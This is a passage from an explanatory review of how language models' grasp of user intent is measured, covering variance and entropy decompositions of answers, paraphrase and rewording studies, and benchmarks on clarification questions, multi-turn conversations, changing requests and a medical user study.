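| By train | B | 6 or 10 | 8 |
| On foot | A | 10 or 14 | 12 |
| On foot | B | 14 or 18 | 16 |

The overall average is 10 minutes and the variance is 24. The answer "2 minutes" is 8 below the average. Of that gap, 4 minutes come from the question being about the train (whose average is 6), 2 from the wording, and 2 from chance. Every other answer splits in the same way. When the evaluator squares these gaps and averages them, the products of different parts cancel out, because deviations from a group's average always sum to zero within the group. This is the law of total variance, applied twice. If $I$ is the intent, $p$ the prompt and $v$ the value of the answer, then

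$$\mathrm{Var}(v) = \mathrm{Var}(E[v \mid I]) + E\big[\mathrm{Var}(E[v \mid p] \mid I)\big] + E\big[\mathrm{Var}(v \mid p)\big]$$

In the example, this is 24 = 16 + 4 + 4. Dividing each term by the total gives intent sensitivity (IS), articulation sensitivity (AS) and model uncertainty (MU):

$$\text{IS} + \text{AS} + \text{MU} = \frac{16}{24} + \frac{4}{24} + \frac{4}{24} = 1$$

A model that fully met the definition of intent comprehension would have an AS of zero, because its answers would have the same distribution under every wording of an intent. MU has no ideal value, because it combines the randomness of sampling, the model's lack of knowledge, and the openness of the request. A high MU is a fault if the user asks for 1 + 1 but desirable if they ask for a random joke.

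If the distributions for every pair of wordings of an intent are within the relaxed definition's tolerance $\varepsilon$ of each other, measured in standard deviations of all the answers, then AS is at most $\varepsilon^2/2$. This holds for any distance that is never smaller than the gap between the averages. A tolerance of half a standard deviation therefore guarantees an AS of at most 0.125. A low AS does not guarantee a small $\varepsilon$, because AS is an average and can be low even when one wording changes the model's answers a lot.

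### The Intent Comprehension Index

Kunievsky and Evans combine the shares into two summary figures. The Meaningful Variability Share (MVS) is the part of the explainable variation that comes from intent:

$$\text{MVS} = \frac{\text{IS}}{\text{IS} + \text{AS}}$$

The Intent Comprehension Index (ICI) is the harmonic mean of MVS and IS, so it is high only when both are high:

$$\text{ICI} = \frac{2 \times \text{MVS} \times \text{IS}}{\text{MVS} + \text{IS}} = \frac{2\,\text{IS}}{1 + \text{IS} + \text{AS}}$$

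The Terminal B example has an MVS of 0.80 and an ICI of 0.73. Since the three shares add up to 1, the index also equals IS / (IS + AS + MU/2), so it penalises random variation half as heavily as variation due to wording.

The paper illustrates the index with three cases:

| Question | IS | AS | MU | MVS | ICI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycles crossing a bridge per hour (Llama 3B) | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.93 | 0.43 | 0.06 |
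| Average daily waiting time (Llama 70B) | 0.76 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Hours a month a city's planning department spends on an activity | 0.163 | 0.693 | 0.144 | 0.19 | 0.18 |

For the bicycle question, the calculation is $2 \times 0.03 / 1.07 \approx 0.06$. The model gave nearly the same wide spread of answers whatever time of day or week the question mentioned. In the planning case, wording mattered most. When the activity was event coordination, some wordings led to answers of around 40 hours, others led to 60–80 hours, and others often led to more than 100.

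The gap between the first two cases comes from the intents as well as the models. The bicycle intents include "morning", "weekdays" and "schooldays", which overlap, so even a well-informed person might give similar figures for them. The waiting-time intents range from bathroom stalls to parcel deliveries, so sensible answers differ widely.

### Loans and other decisions

Variance needs numbers on a meaningful scale. A travel chatbot might recommend Rome, Oslo or Lima, and coding these as 1, 2 and 3 would make Lima twice as far from Rome as Oslo is, for no reason. For such answers, Kunievsky and Evans replace variance with entropy, a measure of how hard an answer is to predict:

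$$H(v) = -\sum_v P(v)\log_2 P(v)$$

Entropy is 0 bits if the answer never varies and 1 bit if two answers are equally likely. It splits in the same way:

$$H(v) = \underbrace{H(v) - H(v \mid I)}_{\text{intent}} + \underbrace{H(v \mid I) - H(v \mid p)}_{\text{wording}} + \underbrace{H(v \mid p)}_{\text{neither}}$$

The intent term measures how much knowing the intent helps predict the answer, and the wording term measures how much knowing the exact prompt helps beyond that. Dividing each term by $H(v)$ again gives shares that add up to 1.

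Suppose a model decides on loans for two applicants, and a bank employee can word the request in two ways. The model approves the strong applicant 90% of the time under both wordings. It approves the weak one 10% of the time under one wording and 50% under the other. The total entropy is 0.971 bits, which falls to 0.675 once the applicant is known and to 0.602 once the wording is known too. IS is therefore 30%, AS 8% and MU 62%. Although AS is only 8%, the weak applicant's chance of a loan depends heavily on the employee's wording.

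Kunievsky and Evans ran a larger test of this kind with 12 loan applicant profiles, 10 wordings and 25 samples of each prompt. Five models decided whether to approve each loan and rated its risk from 1 to 5. The smaller Llama models often changed their answer even when the applicant and wording stayed the same. The two Gemma models' answers depended mostly on the applicant. Llama 70B's answers also depended strongly on the applicant, but some wordings shifted its decisions.

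Kunievsky and Evans suggest that wording may matter more for the risk ratings because neighbouring grades are easy to confuse. Their method of estimating entropy may also contribute, because estimates from small samples are too low on average, which moves some random variation from MU to AS. With 25 samples per prompt, this adds about 3 percentage points to AS for an evenly split yes-or-no decision, and 4 or 5 points for ratings spread evenly over five grades, by a standard approximation.

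### Five models and 120 questions

The main experiment used questions with numerical answers. GPT-4.1 wrote question templates in five domains: transportation, personal finance, health and nutrition, logistics, and social planning. Each template had a gap with 12 possible fillings, each of which counted as an intent. For example, the gap in one template was a food, such as black beans, oatmeal or broccoli, and the question was how many grams of fibre a serving contains.

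The paper's main text could be read as describing 24 questions in total, but the number of responses fits only 24 in each domain, or 120 in total. With 12 intents, 10 wordings and 25 responses to each prompt, the planned total was 360,000 responses per model. The five models gave 1,772,492 valid responses, an average of about 354,500 each.

To write the wordings, Kunievsky and Evans used back-translation:

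1. GPT-4.1 translated the English question through two other languages and back into English. At least one of the two was Chinese, Japanese or Arabic, whose structure is far from that of English.
2. GPT-4.1 then compared the result with the original and discarded it if the meaning or the speaker's perspective had changed.
3. They produced 500 paraphrases of each question and converted them into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning.
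4. A program selected the ten paraphrases whose embeddings were furthest apart, to avoid near-duplicates.

The models were Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 3 27B. A system prompt told them always to give a best guess, and the temperature was 1. GPT-4.1-mini extracted the number from each response. In a sample of 200 responses, two people judged 94% and 91% of these extractions correct.

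Calculating the shares directly from the averages would exaggerate the effect of wording, because an average of 25 varying answers is itself uncertain. For the bicycle question, this uncertainty would add about $0.93/25 \approx 0.04$ to AS, which is as large as the AS that the paper reports. Kunievsky and Evans instead fitted a model that estimates all three sources of variation together. For response $k$ to wording $p$ of intent $i$, it is

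$$y_{ipk} = \mu + u_i + w_{ip} + e_{ipk}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $u_i$ is the effect of the intent, $w_{ip}$ is the effect of the wording, and $e_{ipk}$ is what remains. The variances of the last three terms, each divided by their sum, are IS, AS and MU.

The number of responses per prompt made little difference. With between 5 and 25 responses, average IS stayed between 0.382 and 0.387 and average AS between 0.157 and 0.159. The absolute levels are less certain than these narrow ranges suggest. In a second check, which compared assumptions about the shape of the distribution, AS was between 0.262 and 0.268. Even the standard assumption gave 0.266 in that check, and the paper does not explain why this is so much higher than 0.157.

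### Why the small models had a higher MVS

Changes in intent explained about 20% of the variation in the two smallest Llama models' answers and about 50% in those of the three larger models. Size did not explain all the differences in IS, since Gemma 12B scored almost as high as Llama 70B, which has nearly six times as many parameters. Llama 70B had the highest IS in health and transportation, and Gemma 27B had the highest in the other three domains. Kunievsky and Evans present the link with size as a description of these five models, whose training also differed.

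However, the two smallest models had a higher MVS. Shares of roughly the following sizes would produce this pattern (the IS values are close to the reported ones, and the rest are invented):

| | IS | AS | MU | MVS | ICI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| Larger model | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.69 | 0.58 |

MVS ignores MU. Most of the variation in the small model's answers is random, but the little that is systematic comes mainly from intent. Kunievsky and Evans argue that this does not show better comprehension, because the model's answers barely separate one intent from another. A user who asks it once about black beans and once about broccoli will learn little from the difference between its answers. ICI accounts for this and ranks the larger models higher.

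Kunievsky and Evans also say that AS must be small when a model hardly responds to intent. That doesn't fully explain the smaller models' higher MVS, because adding random noise to a model's answers lowers IS and AS in the same proportion and leaves MVS unchanged. The larger models' systematic variation did depend more on wording. Kunievsky and Evans interpret this as overfitting to surface features, but the larger models may instead have noticed small differences in meaning between the paraphrases.

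### Whether the paraphrases kept their meaning

All variation that AS measures counts against a model, so the paraphrases must express the same intent. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) formalizes this condition for any such decomposition by requiring that all versions of a prompt measure the same thing.

Two people compared 200 of the paraphrases with their originals. They judged that 95% and 91% kept the intent:

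| | Second person: same intent | Second person: different intent |
|---|---|---|
| First person: same intent | 175 | 15 |
| First person: different intent | 7 | 3 |

Few paraphrases seem to have been badly wrong, since the two people agreed in rejecting only three. But 25, or one in eight, were rejected by at least one of them. Their agreement was only 0.16 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Kunievsky and Evans correctly point out that this statistic tends to be low when nearly all the judgments are the same, but the check is still a poor guide to which paraphrases are faulty.

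The change in meaning is often slight. One question asks how many "crates of apples" supermarkets in New York City receive per day, and its paraphrase asks about "apples boxes". A box may hold fewer apples than a crate, so a higher number might be a reasonable answer to the paraphrase. If one wording in ten changed the meaning enough to move the average answer by one standard deviation, it would add about 0.09 to AS for that question. Choosing the paraphrases that are furthest apart may also favour those whose meaning has changed.

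Kunievsky and Evans accept that drift can distort the absolute shares, but argue that it is unlikely to explain differences between models because every model received the same prompts. That argument holds only if drift affects all models equally. A model that distinguishes crates from boxes will have a higher AS than one that ignores the difference, so drift could make the more perceptive model look worse. An evaluator could test this by removing every paraphrase that either person rejected and checking whether AS falls more for the larger models than for the smaller ones.

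Unclear original questions cause a similar problem. One template is a question about the average number of meals a household prepares "using" something, and the words that fill the blank include "weekdays" and "holidays". Preparing meals "using weekdays" has no clear meaning, so different wordings may lead a model to interpret the question differently.

### How far apart the intents are

IS depends on the evaluator's choice of intents as well as on the model. For example, one question is about the average body mass index of groups such as adults, college students and female nurses, whose true averages are fairly close. Another is about the annual US production of goods including corn and cotton, whose totals differ about a hundredfold.

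Suppose that a model handles wording equally well on two questions. On both, the effect of wording has a standard deviation of 1 and random variation has one of 2. If the standard deviation between intents is 2 on the first question and 10 on the second, the shares differ greatly:

| Spread between intents | IS | AS | MU | ICI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.97 |

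An evaluator can therefore raise a model's index by choosing intents whose answers are further apart. Kunievsky and Evans try to limit this by changing only one element of each question, which they regard as a strict test because the rest of the wording gives no clues. This keeps the form of the questions constant, but the distance between their answers can still vary. The index is most useful for comparing models on the same questions, and a pass mark such as 0.8 would mean little by itself.

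Answers in social planning were more sensitive to wording than those in health and nutrition, transportation or personal finance, but the domains are hard to compare because each has its own questions with its own spread of answers. The domains are also loosely defined. Personal finance includes a question about how much protein and fibre Americans eat, and health and nutrition includes one about how many taxis and buses operate in New York City.

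Even on the same questions, a model can raise its IS by exaggerating the difference between groups. If it gave the average body mass index as 15 for athletes and 45 for middle-aged adults, its answers would separate the groups better than accurate answers would.

Temperature also affects the index. If the model in the Terminal B example always gave its average answer to each prompt, MU would fall to zero and the index would rise from 0.73 to 0.80, even though its average answers would be the same. Kunievsky and Evans repeated part of the experiment at temperatures of about 0.5 and 0.2. MU fell, especially in the small models, but the larger models still responded more to wording.

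### Equal averages and consistent errors

The variance method compares only average answers across intents, so it misses differences in their spread. Suppose a model always gives 4 minutes as the wait for a train, and gives either 0 or 8 minutes, equally often, as the wait for a bus. Each answer shows which wait the question was about, but both averages are 4, so IS is zero. Kunievsky and Evans acknowledge this limit and consider averages and variances a practical compromise. The entropy version detects the difference and gives an IS of 67%. But it treats 4 and 5 minutes as no more alike than 4 and 400, so it suits categories better than quantities.

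Neither version measures whether the answers are correct, so a model that consistently swaps two answers can still get a perfect index. A different decomposition can detect the error. Anthropic's alignment blog describes research that divides an AI system's errors into bias, which is how far its average answer is from the right one, and variance:

$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}$$

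If a model always says the train takes 15 minutes and the walk takes 4, when the reverse is true, its squared error on each question is $11^2 = 121$, all of it due to bias. An evaluator needs the right answers to calculate this bias, and Kunievsky and Evans designed their method to avoid needing them.

Kunievsky and Evans chose estimation questions partly because their method decomposes variation in a model's answers, and questions with one right answer may leave no variation to decompose. This happens only if the answer is the same for every intent. If an evaluator asks for the capitals of 12 countries and the model always gets them right, the answers vary between countries and IS is 1. But every other model that gets them right will also score 1, so easy factual questions can't rank strong models.

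The experiment's handling of failed responses could also hide some effects of wording. If a response contained no definite answer, the researchers discarded it and tried again, up to 125 times per prompt. A model that refused to answer one wording nine times in ten could therefore look stable. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026), which uses a similar method for survey questions about culture, marks the random variation as undefined when a model gives fewer than two valid responses, so that refusals aren't mistaken for stability. Refusals are probably rare for questions about fibre, but they would matter for the dangerous-sounding requests in XSTest.

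### Decomposing right and wrong answers

When reference answers exist, Kunievsky and Evans suggest setting $V$ to 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one. The shares then show where a model's errors come from. A high AS means the model's success depends on the wording, and a high MU means it answers the same prompt correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others. A high IS, otherwise a good sign, here means the model reliably fails on certain intents.

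The evaluator can also give partial credit or accept a range of answers. Kunievsky and Evans warn that labeling answers only as acceptable or unacceptable loses information. Two models may give acceptable answers equally often, even if one always gives nearly the same answer and the other switches between quite different ones.

Romanou and colleagues applied a two-part version of this decomposition to the marks in Brittlebench. Differences between versions of the same question accounted for roughly half of the total variation in most of the open models, and for more than 25% in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The share would be 31% for the unsteady model in the earlier example, which got 20 of 100 questions right under only one of two wordings.

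Wording can account for half of the variation in marks in two models that give users very different experiences. If a model is 80% accurate, two random versions of the same question will get different marks about 16% of the time. If it is 98% accurate, they will differ only 2% of the time, because the marks vary much less overall.

Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so their figures include random variation, and they describe the figures as upper limits on the effect of the changes. Random variation can be large. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that the choice of prompt explained 4% of the variance in fluency, a measure of creative output, while repeated sampling explained 34%. A study that took one sample per prompt could easily have attributed much of that 34% to the prompts.

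The number of wordings matters as well as the number of attempts. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on a closely related method, estimates the variance due to prompts at 0.053 in a simulated example. The confidence interval runs from 0.016 to 0.996 because the example has only four prompts. Kunievsky and Evans used ten wordings of each question, and their headline figures average over many questions. Their AS for any one question is less reliable, and sampling more responses would not fix that.

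### Political statements in six forms

*Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (Huang, Padó and Weeber, July 2026) applied the method to political opinions, which have no reference answers. The study used 239 statements from websites that help people decide how to vote, such as "Organizers of events should be able to request a vaccination certificate upon entry." Four models rated their agreement with each statement from 1 to 7, with 30 samples per prompt.

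In one study, researchers reworded statements by making specific changes in grammar instead of using back-translation, and they checked every rewrite by hand. The results are easier to interpret this way, because an evaluator can see which kind of rewording changed a model's answer. Four kinds of rewrite kept the meaning: switching between active and passive, starting with "It is", starting with "What", and replacing a verb such as "request" with a phrase such as "make a request for". Two other kinds reversed the meaning, so a model that understands the statements should reverse its rating.

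Huang and colleagues report the raw variance due to wording, and conclude that larger models are less sensitive to it. The table adds its share of the total variance, which is AS as Kunievsky and Evans define it:

| Rewrite | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active/passive | 0.62 (21%) | 0.19 (12%) | 0.23 (18%) | 0.08 (12%) |
| "It is…" | 0.76 (24%) | 0.42 (24%) | 0.40 (29%) | 0.18 (25%) |
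| "What…" | 0.72 (24%) | 0.34 (20%) | 0.35 (27%) | 0.16 (23%) |
| Verb phrase | 0.20 (7%) | 0.14 (8%) | 0.17 (13%) | 0.04 (7%) |

For every rewrite, the larger model in each family had lower raw variance, often by half or more. The shares fell much less, and for Gemma they did not fall on two of the four rewrites. The larger models gave ratings closer to neutral on every subject, which reduced both the variance due to wording and the variance due to content. The raw variance is therefore useful for estimating how many points a rewrite will move a rating, while the share is needed to tell whether the model responds more to content than to grammar.

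Models had the most trouble with statements whose meanings were reversed. When a model clearly took a side on both versions of a statement, the worst kind of rewrite led to a rating on the wrong side in 14% to 27% of cases, depending on the model. Because a correct reversal also changes the rating, a model that understands the reversed statements perfectly will have a high AS unless the evaluator flips their scale before the decomposition.

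The two studies found different effects of model size, since Kunievsky and Evans found that larger models responded more to wording. They used different tasks, paraphrases and models, so neither result is a good basis for a general rule. Random variation was also small in all four of Huang and colleagues' models, including the two with 4 billion parameters, but it dominated the estimates for the small Llama models.

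Together, the two studies tested eight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, none of them a leading model of 2026. Kunievsky and Evans recommend next trying the method on models that reason at length, with harder rewordings, since such models may ignore small changes and still fail on particular phrasings. They also suggest using it on AI agents. An evaluator could give an agent the same statistical analysis in several wordings and measure how much its choice of variables depends on the goal and how much on the phrasing.

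## Intent that is unstated, ambiguous or changing

The tests described so far mostly use requests that contain everything the model needs, such as "What is the fastest way to Terminal B on foot?" The evaluator decides what an imagined user wants, writes it out in full and assumes that a competent reader would interpret it in only one way. Paraphrases of these requests are also complete, because evaluators try to discard any that lose part of the meaning. Real passengers often leave something out, and some want something different by the end of a conversation. A model can do well on complete requests and still serve these passengers badly.

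### When to infer, ask or revise

Four situations call for different responses:

| Situation | What the passenger writes | A good response |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | "Which gate do I need?", with no flight number | Ask for the flight number |
| Ambiguity | "When is the last train?", at an airport with a shuttle and a line into the city | Ask which train, or give both times |
| Implied purpose | "Terminal B is so far, any shortcuts?" | Infer that the passenger wants the quickest route |
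| Change of mind | "Actually, I'd rather walk", after asking for the fastest route | Revise the route and keep the destination |

The right response also depends on the setting. If the assistant can look up the passenger's booking, asking for the flight number wastes time.

A simple calculation shows when a question is worth the trouble. Suppose that the model's best guess about the user's meaning is right with probability $p$, that a wrong guess costs the user $L$ minutes, and that a question costs $c$ minutes and settles the matter. Asking is better than guessing when

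$$(1-p)L > c$$

Suppose 80% of people who ask about the last train mean the shuttle, and a wrong answer delays the others by an hour. Guessing that they mean the shuttle then loses 12 minutes per person on average, so it is much better to ask a clarifying question that takes half a minute. When someone asks about shortcuts to Terminal B, the likeliest interpretation is almost certainly right ($p$ is close to 1), and a question would only annoy them.

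### Why a sensible question can lose marks

On a fixed benchmark, nobody replies to the model's questions, and a response such as "Which train do you mean?" earns no credit because it does not contain the reference answer. Suppose 100 items each have two equally likely readings, and the reference answer fits only one. A model that always guesses will score about 50%, while a model that always asks will score zero, although users might well prefer the model that asks.

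Benchmarks can also count a correct guess as understanding. *EgoUseBench* (2026) tests AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software) that receive images from the user's viewpoint. In 112 runs with requests that might need clarifying, the agents ended with the right item 78 times. In 69 of those 78 runs, the agent chose while the request still fitted at least two items that required different choices. The agent got a reply that settled the choice beforehand in only three of the 78. The agents mostly did not check, and their 70% success rate suggests that the right item was often the more natural guess.

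In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when parts of a request are unclear. They took 48 computer tasks and wrote six weaker versions of each, in which the goal, the context or the constraints were ambiguous or missing. One task asks for the number of lines in a file. One ambiguous version asks for a suitable summary, and another version names the file without saying what to produce. They tested five models, each in four software setups, for a total of 20,160 runs.

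Unclear goals lowered the completion rate by 57.2 percentage points. But the agents got no replies to their questions, and a run that ended with an agent waiting for one counted as incomplete, so part of this fall reflects reasonable behaviour. To estimate how much asking could have helped, Huang, Li and colleagues replaced the result of every run that included a question with the same system's average success on the complete version of the task. In the raw results, agents did worse when the goal was missing than when it was ambiguous. After the adjustment, the order reversed. Counting questions as failures had therefore affected which problem looked worse, as well as how bad each one looked. (The adjustment is generous, since it assumes that the user's reply would restore all the missing information.)

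When constraints were unclear, agents still finished almost as many tasks as before, but their compliance with the intended rules fell by 73.0 points. Most of these violations remained even after accounting for the estimated benefit of the agents' questions. The evaluators enforced the original rules even when the task did not state them, so some violations may mean only that an agent failed to guess an unstated rule. However, a careful assistant would ask before opening a file of someone's passwords.

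### Whether models ask useful questions

A model has to decide both when to ask and what to ask. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompting alone did not teach models to do this. They either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. The paper trains models with a reward for useful questions. If $x$ is the conversation so far, $r$ is the user's reply and $a^*$ is the right answer, the value of a question is roughly

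$$\log P(a^* \mid x, r) - \log P(a^* \mid x)$$

with both probabilities coming from a separate, unchanging model. "Which train do you mean?" might raise the probability of the right departure time from 0.5 to 0.95, a gain of 0.64. "Could you tell me more?" might get the reply "I don't want to miss it", which leaves the probability at 0.5 and gains nothing.

In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) found that few of the questions agents asked addressed what the user had left out. They held 74 tasks fixed and varied who asked for them. A language model played 44 people, including experts, retired people and students. It rewrote each instruction in the words of the person it was playing, which could omit requirements or add new ones, and answered up to five questions from the agent. Nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met an average of 68.9% of the requirements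 when given the original instructions and 44.1% when given the rewritten ones.

Only 24% of the agents' 609 questions were about a requirement that the user had omitted. The others may still have been useful, because some users want to approve a step before the agent takes it. But asking more questions does not solve the problem by itself. Requiring GPT-6 Astra to ask a question was not enough to make up the loss, and neither was showing it a profile of the user. *Asking What Matters* (2026) also found that performance on software tasks often levelled off or fell as the number of questions grew. Extra questions burdened the user and brought in irrelevant or unusable information.

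Li, Cao and colleagues also found that in 59.9% of the cases where an agent lost points, it acted on what the user had raised but still got a requirement wrong, which could be a failure of understanding or of execution. In another 11.2%, the user had asked the agent to stop, and the scoring program counted the stop as a failure. For example, one simulated user wanted to confirm a fixed price before an offer went out. MiniMax M3 stopped without sending the offer, so it failed the task, but the user gave it five out of five.

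### Requests revealed a piece at a time

Users can also supply missing information without being asked. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) studied this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* by splitting complete benchmark questions into pieces. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out when he will have 60. The simulated user starts with "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" and then reveals at most one more fact per message. The answer is five hours, but a model that has not yet been given the melting rate may answer three and then have to change its answer.

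"LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation" tested 15 models on 600 questions from six kinds of task, with ten simulated conversations per question for each model. Scores were on average 39% lower when the simulated user revealed the question piece by piece than when the model received the complete question at once. GPT-4.1's score, for example, fell from 91.7% to 70.7% on school mathematics and from 96.6% to 72.6% on writing code.

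Rewording explains little of this. When Laban and colleagues put all the pieces into one message as a list, models kept 95.1% of their original performance. Forgetting does not fully explain it either. In a smaller test on four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 90.9% with the list and 59.1% in conversation. When the user repeated all the facts in a final message, its score rose only to 76.6%, so the earlier conversation still lowered its score. The researchers found that models often proposed a full solution too early, filled the gaps with assumptions and then relied on their own earlier answer.

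Performance fell mainly because the models became less reliable. For each question, the researchers ranked the scores from the ten conversations and compared those near the top with those near the bottom. The near-best scores fell by 16% on average, while the gap between near-best and near-worst more than doubled, to about 50 points. The models usually had the ability to solve the problem, but whether they did depended heavily on how the conversation went.

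This design tests whether a model waits for information and combines it. It provides little evidence about whether a model can infer an unstated purpose, because the user has stated everything by the last message. The simulated user was unusually cooperative, since it never forgot a fact or gave up in frustration, but it was also unusually slow to reveal information. In a follow-up test with two models, even splitting the request into just two messages caused the problem.

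### Changes of mind and changes of task

In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) study requests that change during a conversation. Their simulated users can reveal a detail ("I am vegan"), revise one (a restaurant in Brooklyn rather than anywhere in New York) or switch to a related task (booking a table after finding a restaurant). They build each conversation backwards from an existing benchmark question, so the final request is the same as the original question and the original scoring rule still applies. The table shows GPT 5.5's accuracy on four benchmarks when each kind of change happened twice.

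| Benchmark | One message | Details revealed | Details revised | Task switched | All three kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 99.0% | 96.0% | 97.0% | 87.5% | 80.5% |
| BIRD-SQL (database queries) | 80% | 76% | 77% | 65% | 71% |
| BrowseComp+ (research questions) | 65% | 46% | 61% | 62% | 57% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 86% | 80% | 90% | 82% | 80% |

On GSM8K, simple corrections lowered GPT 5.5's accuracy very little, while changes of task lowered it much more. The other rows give rougher estimates. SWE-bench Verified had only 50 tasks here, so the fall from 86% to 80% is a difference of three tasks.

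Some of the study's most dramatic results are poor evidence about intent. Three of the nine models, including GPT 5.1, fell to 0% on SWE-bench Verified. GPT 5.1 used up its allowance of 100 tool calls per turn, mostly searching files. DeepSeek V3.2, with an allowance of 200, scored 76% with and without the changes.

To check whether long conversations were the problem, Tack and colleagues added messages that repeated earlier ones. GPT 5.1 scored 87.0% on GSM8K with four turns and 87.5% when repetition extended the conversation to seven. With seven turns and six real changes, it scored 82.0%. The last two scores differ by only 11 problems out of 200, so the result suggests but does not prove that the changes matter more than the length.

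In another check, the researchers restated exactly what the user currently wanted at every turn, to separate keeping track of a request from acting on it. After task switches on BIRD-SQL, this raised GPT 5.5's accuracy from 65% to 75%, compared with 80% when the request came in a single message. About two thirds of the loss therefore seems to come from losing track of the request. The rest remained even when the model was told what the user wanted. These proportions are approximate because the test used only 100 questions.

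The user's meaning is also least certain when the task changes. In one example, a user who has been asking for a list of bank customers says, "Hold on, instead of listing them, I want the count." The reference answer keeps the earlier conditions on sex, birth year and district. That is the natural reading here, but in other conversations a new task may well come with new conditions, and a careful assistant might ask whether the old ones still apply.

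A user may also suggest a change and then decide against it. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, give the example of a shopper who is buying four bags, considers two and then settles on four after all. The total should stay at $300. They compared four versions of each of 414 tasks on eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna:

| Conversation | Average accuracy |
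|---|---|
| Details revealed over several turns | 55.4% |
| The same, with extra questions that change nothing | 51.0% |
| The same, with a proposed change that the user accepts | 49.9% |
| The same, with a proposed change that the user rejects | 47.4% |

Rejected changes lowered accuracy even when the model had no earlier turns to remember. Accuracy was 91.7% when a single message stated the original task, and 84.2% when the message also proposed and rejected a change. In the longer conversations, 59.6% of the new errors after a rejection contained the rejected detail. This fits the researchers' explanation that models treat anything the user mentions as if it still applied.

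The drop from 91.7% to 55.4% shows that newer models still have trouble with requests spread over several turns, but part of the drop may come from the test itself. On database tasks, five of the eight models scored between 42% and 43% in the basic conversation, although they differ widely in general ability. This suggests that how the test presents or scores these tasks limits their scores.

### The evaluator's own reading

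When an instruction is unclear, a scoring program can also reject a model's reasonable interpretation of it. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, studied this with OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in desktop software and web browsers. They rewrote the instructions to make the success criteria explicit and gave each agent three attempts at both versions.

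| Model | Original, one attempt | Clarified, one attempt | Original, all three attempts | Clarified, all three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 68.1% | 45.4% | 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 73.1% | 61.2% | 67.3% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% | 55.5% | 35.7% | 38.2% |

GPT-5 gained more than ten points with the clarified instructions and no change to the model, so at least some of its failures under the original wording were not due to a lack of skill. But the researchers based the clarifications on the scoring scripts. If a user asks for a smaller picture and the script accepts only one width, the clarified instruction will name that width, even if the user would have been happy with several. The gain therefore comes both from resolving real ambiguity and from telling the model what the script checks.

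In another version, a simulated user told the agent what was wrong after a failed attempt, and the agent could try again up to five times. GPT-5 reached 73.0%, compared with 64.5% when it was told only that it had failed, so the explanations helped beyond the extra attempts. However, the simulated user also had information from the scoring program, and real users can rarely explain a failure so precisely.

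The evaluator's reading matters even more in Li, Lyu and colleagues' *ConsintBench* (2025), which tests whether models understand what consumers want. It contains more than 200,000 comments on over 1,400 products. A model reads the discussion of a product, writes a questionnaire about the main concerns, then answers it. The evaluators organise the comments into a five-level tree, from how people use the product to how they want it improved, and measure how much of the tree the questionnaire covers. To judge the answers, they retrieve related comments and infer the majority opinion.

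Among the 20 models, OpenAI's o3 scored highest for correct answers, at 80.4%, while GPT-5 scored 62.7%. Every model covered less than 0.1% of the deepest level. The paper takes the results as a sign that even advanced models struggle with deep intent, but a short questionnaire may leave out most of a large tree even if its author understood the discussion.

ConsintBench is useful for testing whether a model can summarise what a group thinks, but much less useful for testing whether it understands one person's request. For example, a model could correctly conclude that most suitcase buyers want a lighter suitcase, yet misunderstand a customer who needs a strong one and recommend the lightest.

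### People using models for medical decisions

All the multi-turn tests above used simulated users. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised study of 1,298 people in the UK. Each participant read about a patient with everyday symptoms, then had to choose a course of action, from self-care to an ambulance, and name the medical conditions behind that choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. Participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or were in a control group that used whatever they normally would, usually a web search.

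When the models received the full scenario themselves, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right course of action about as often as the people who used the models, and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

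For the conditions, the transcripts show where the loss occurred:

| Stage | Share with a relevant condition |
|---|---|
| The model reads the full scenario | 94.9% |
| The model talks to a participant (average of three models) | 68.6% |
| The participant gives a final answer | under 34.5% |

The first fall, of about 26 points, happened while the participant was describing the problem. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with incomplete information. In seven of those 16, the participant later mentioned more symptoms, sometimes in reply to a question from the model. Users left this information out, but patients often don't know which symptoms matter, which is why doctors interview them. A model that answers immediately when it should have asked for more information is therefore partly responsible for the omission.

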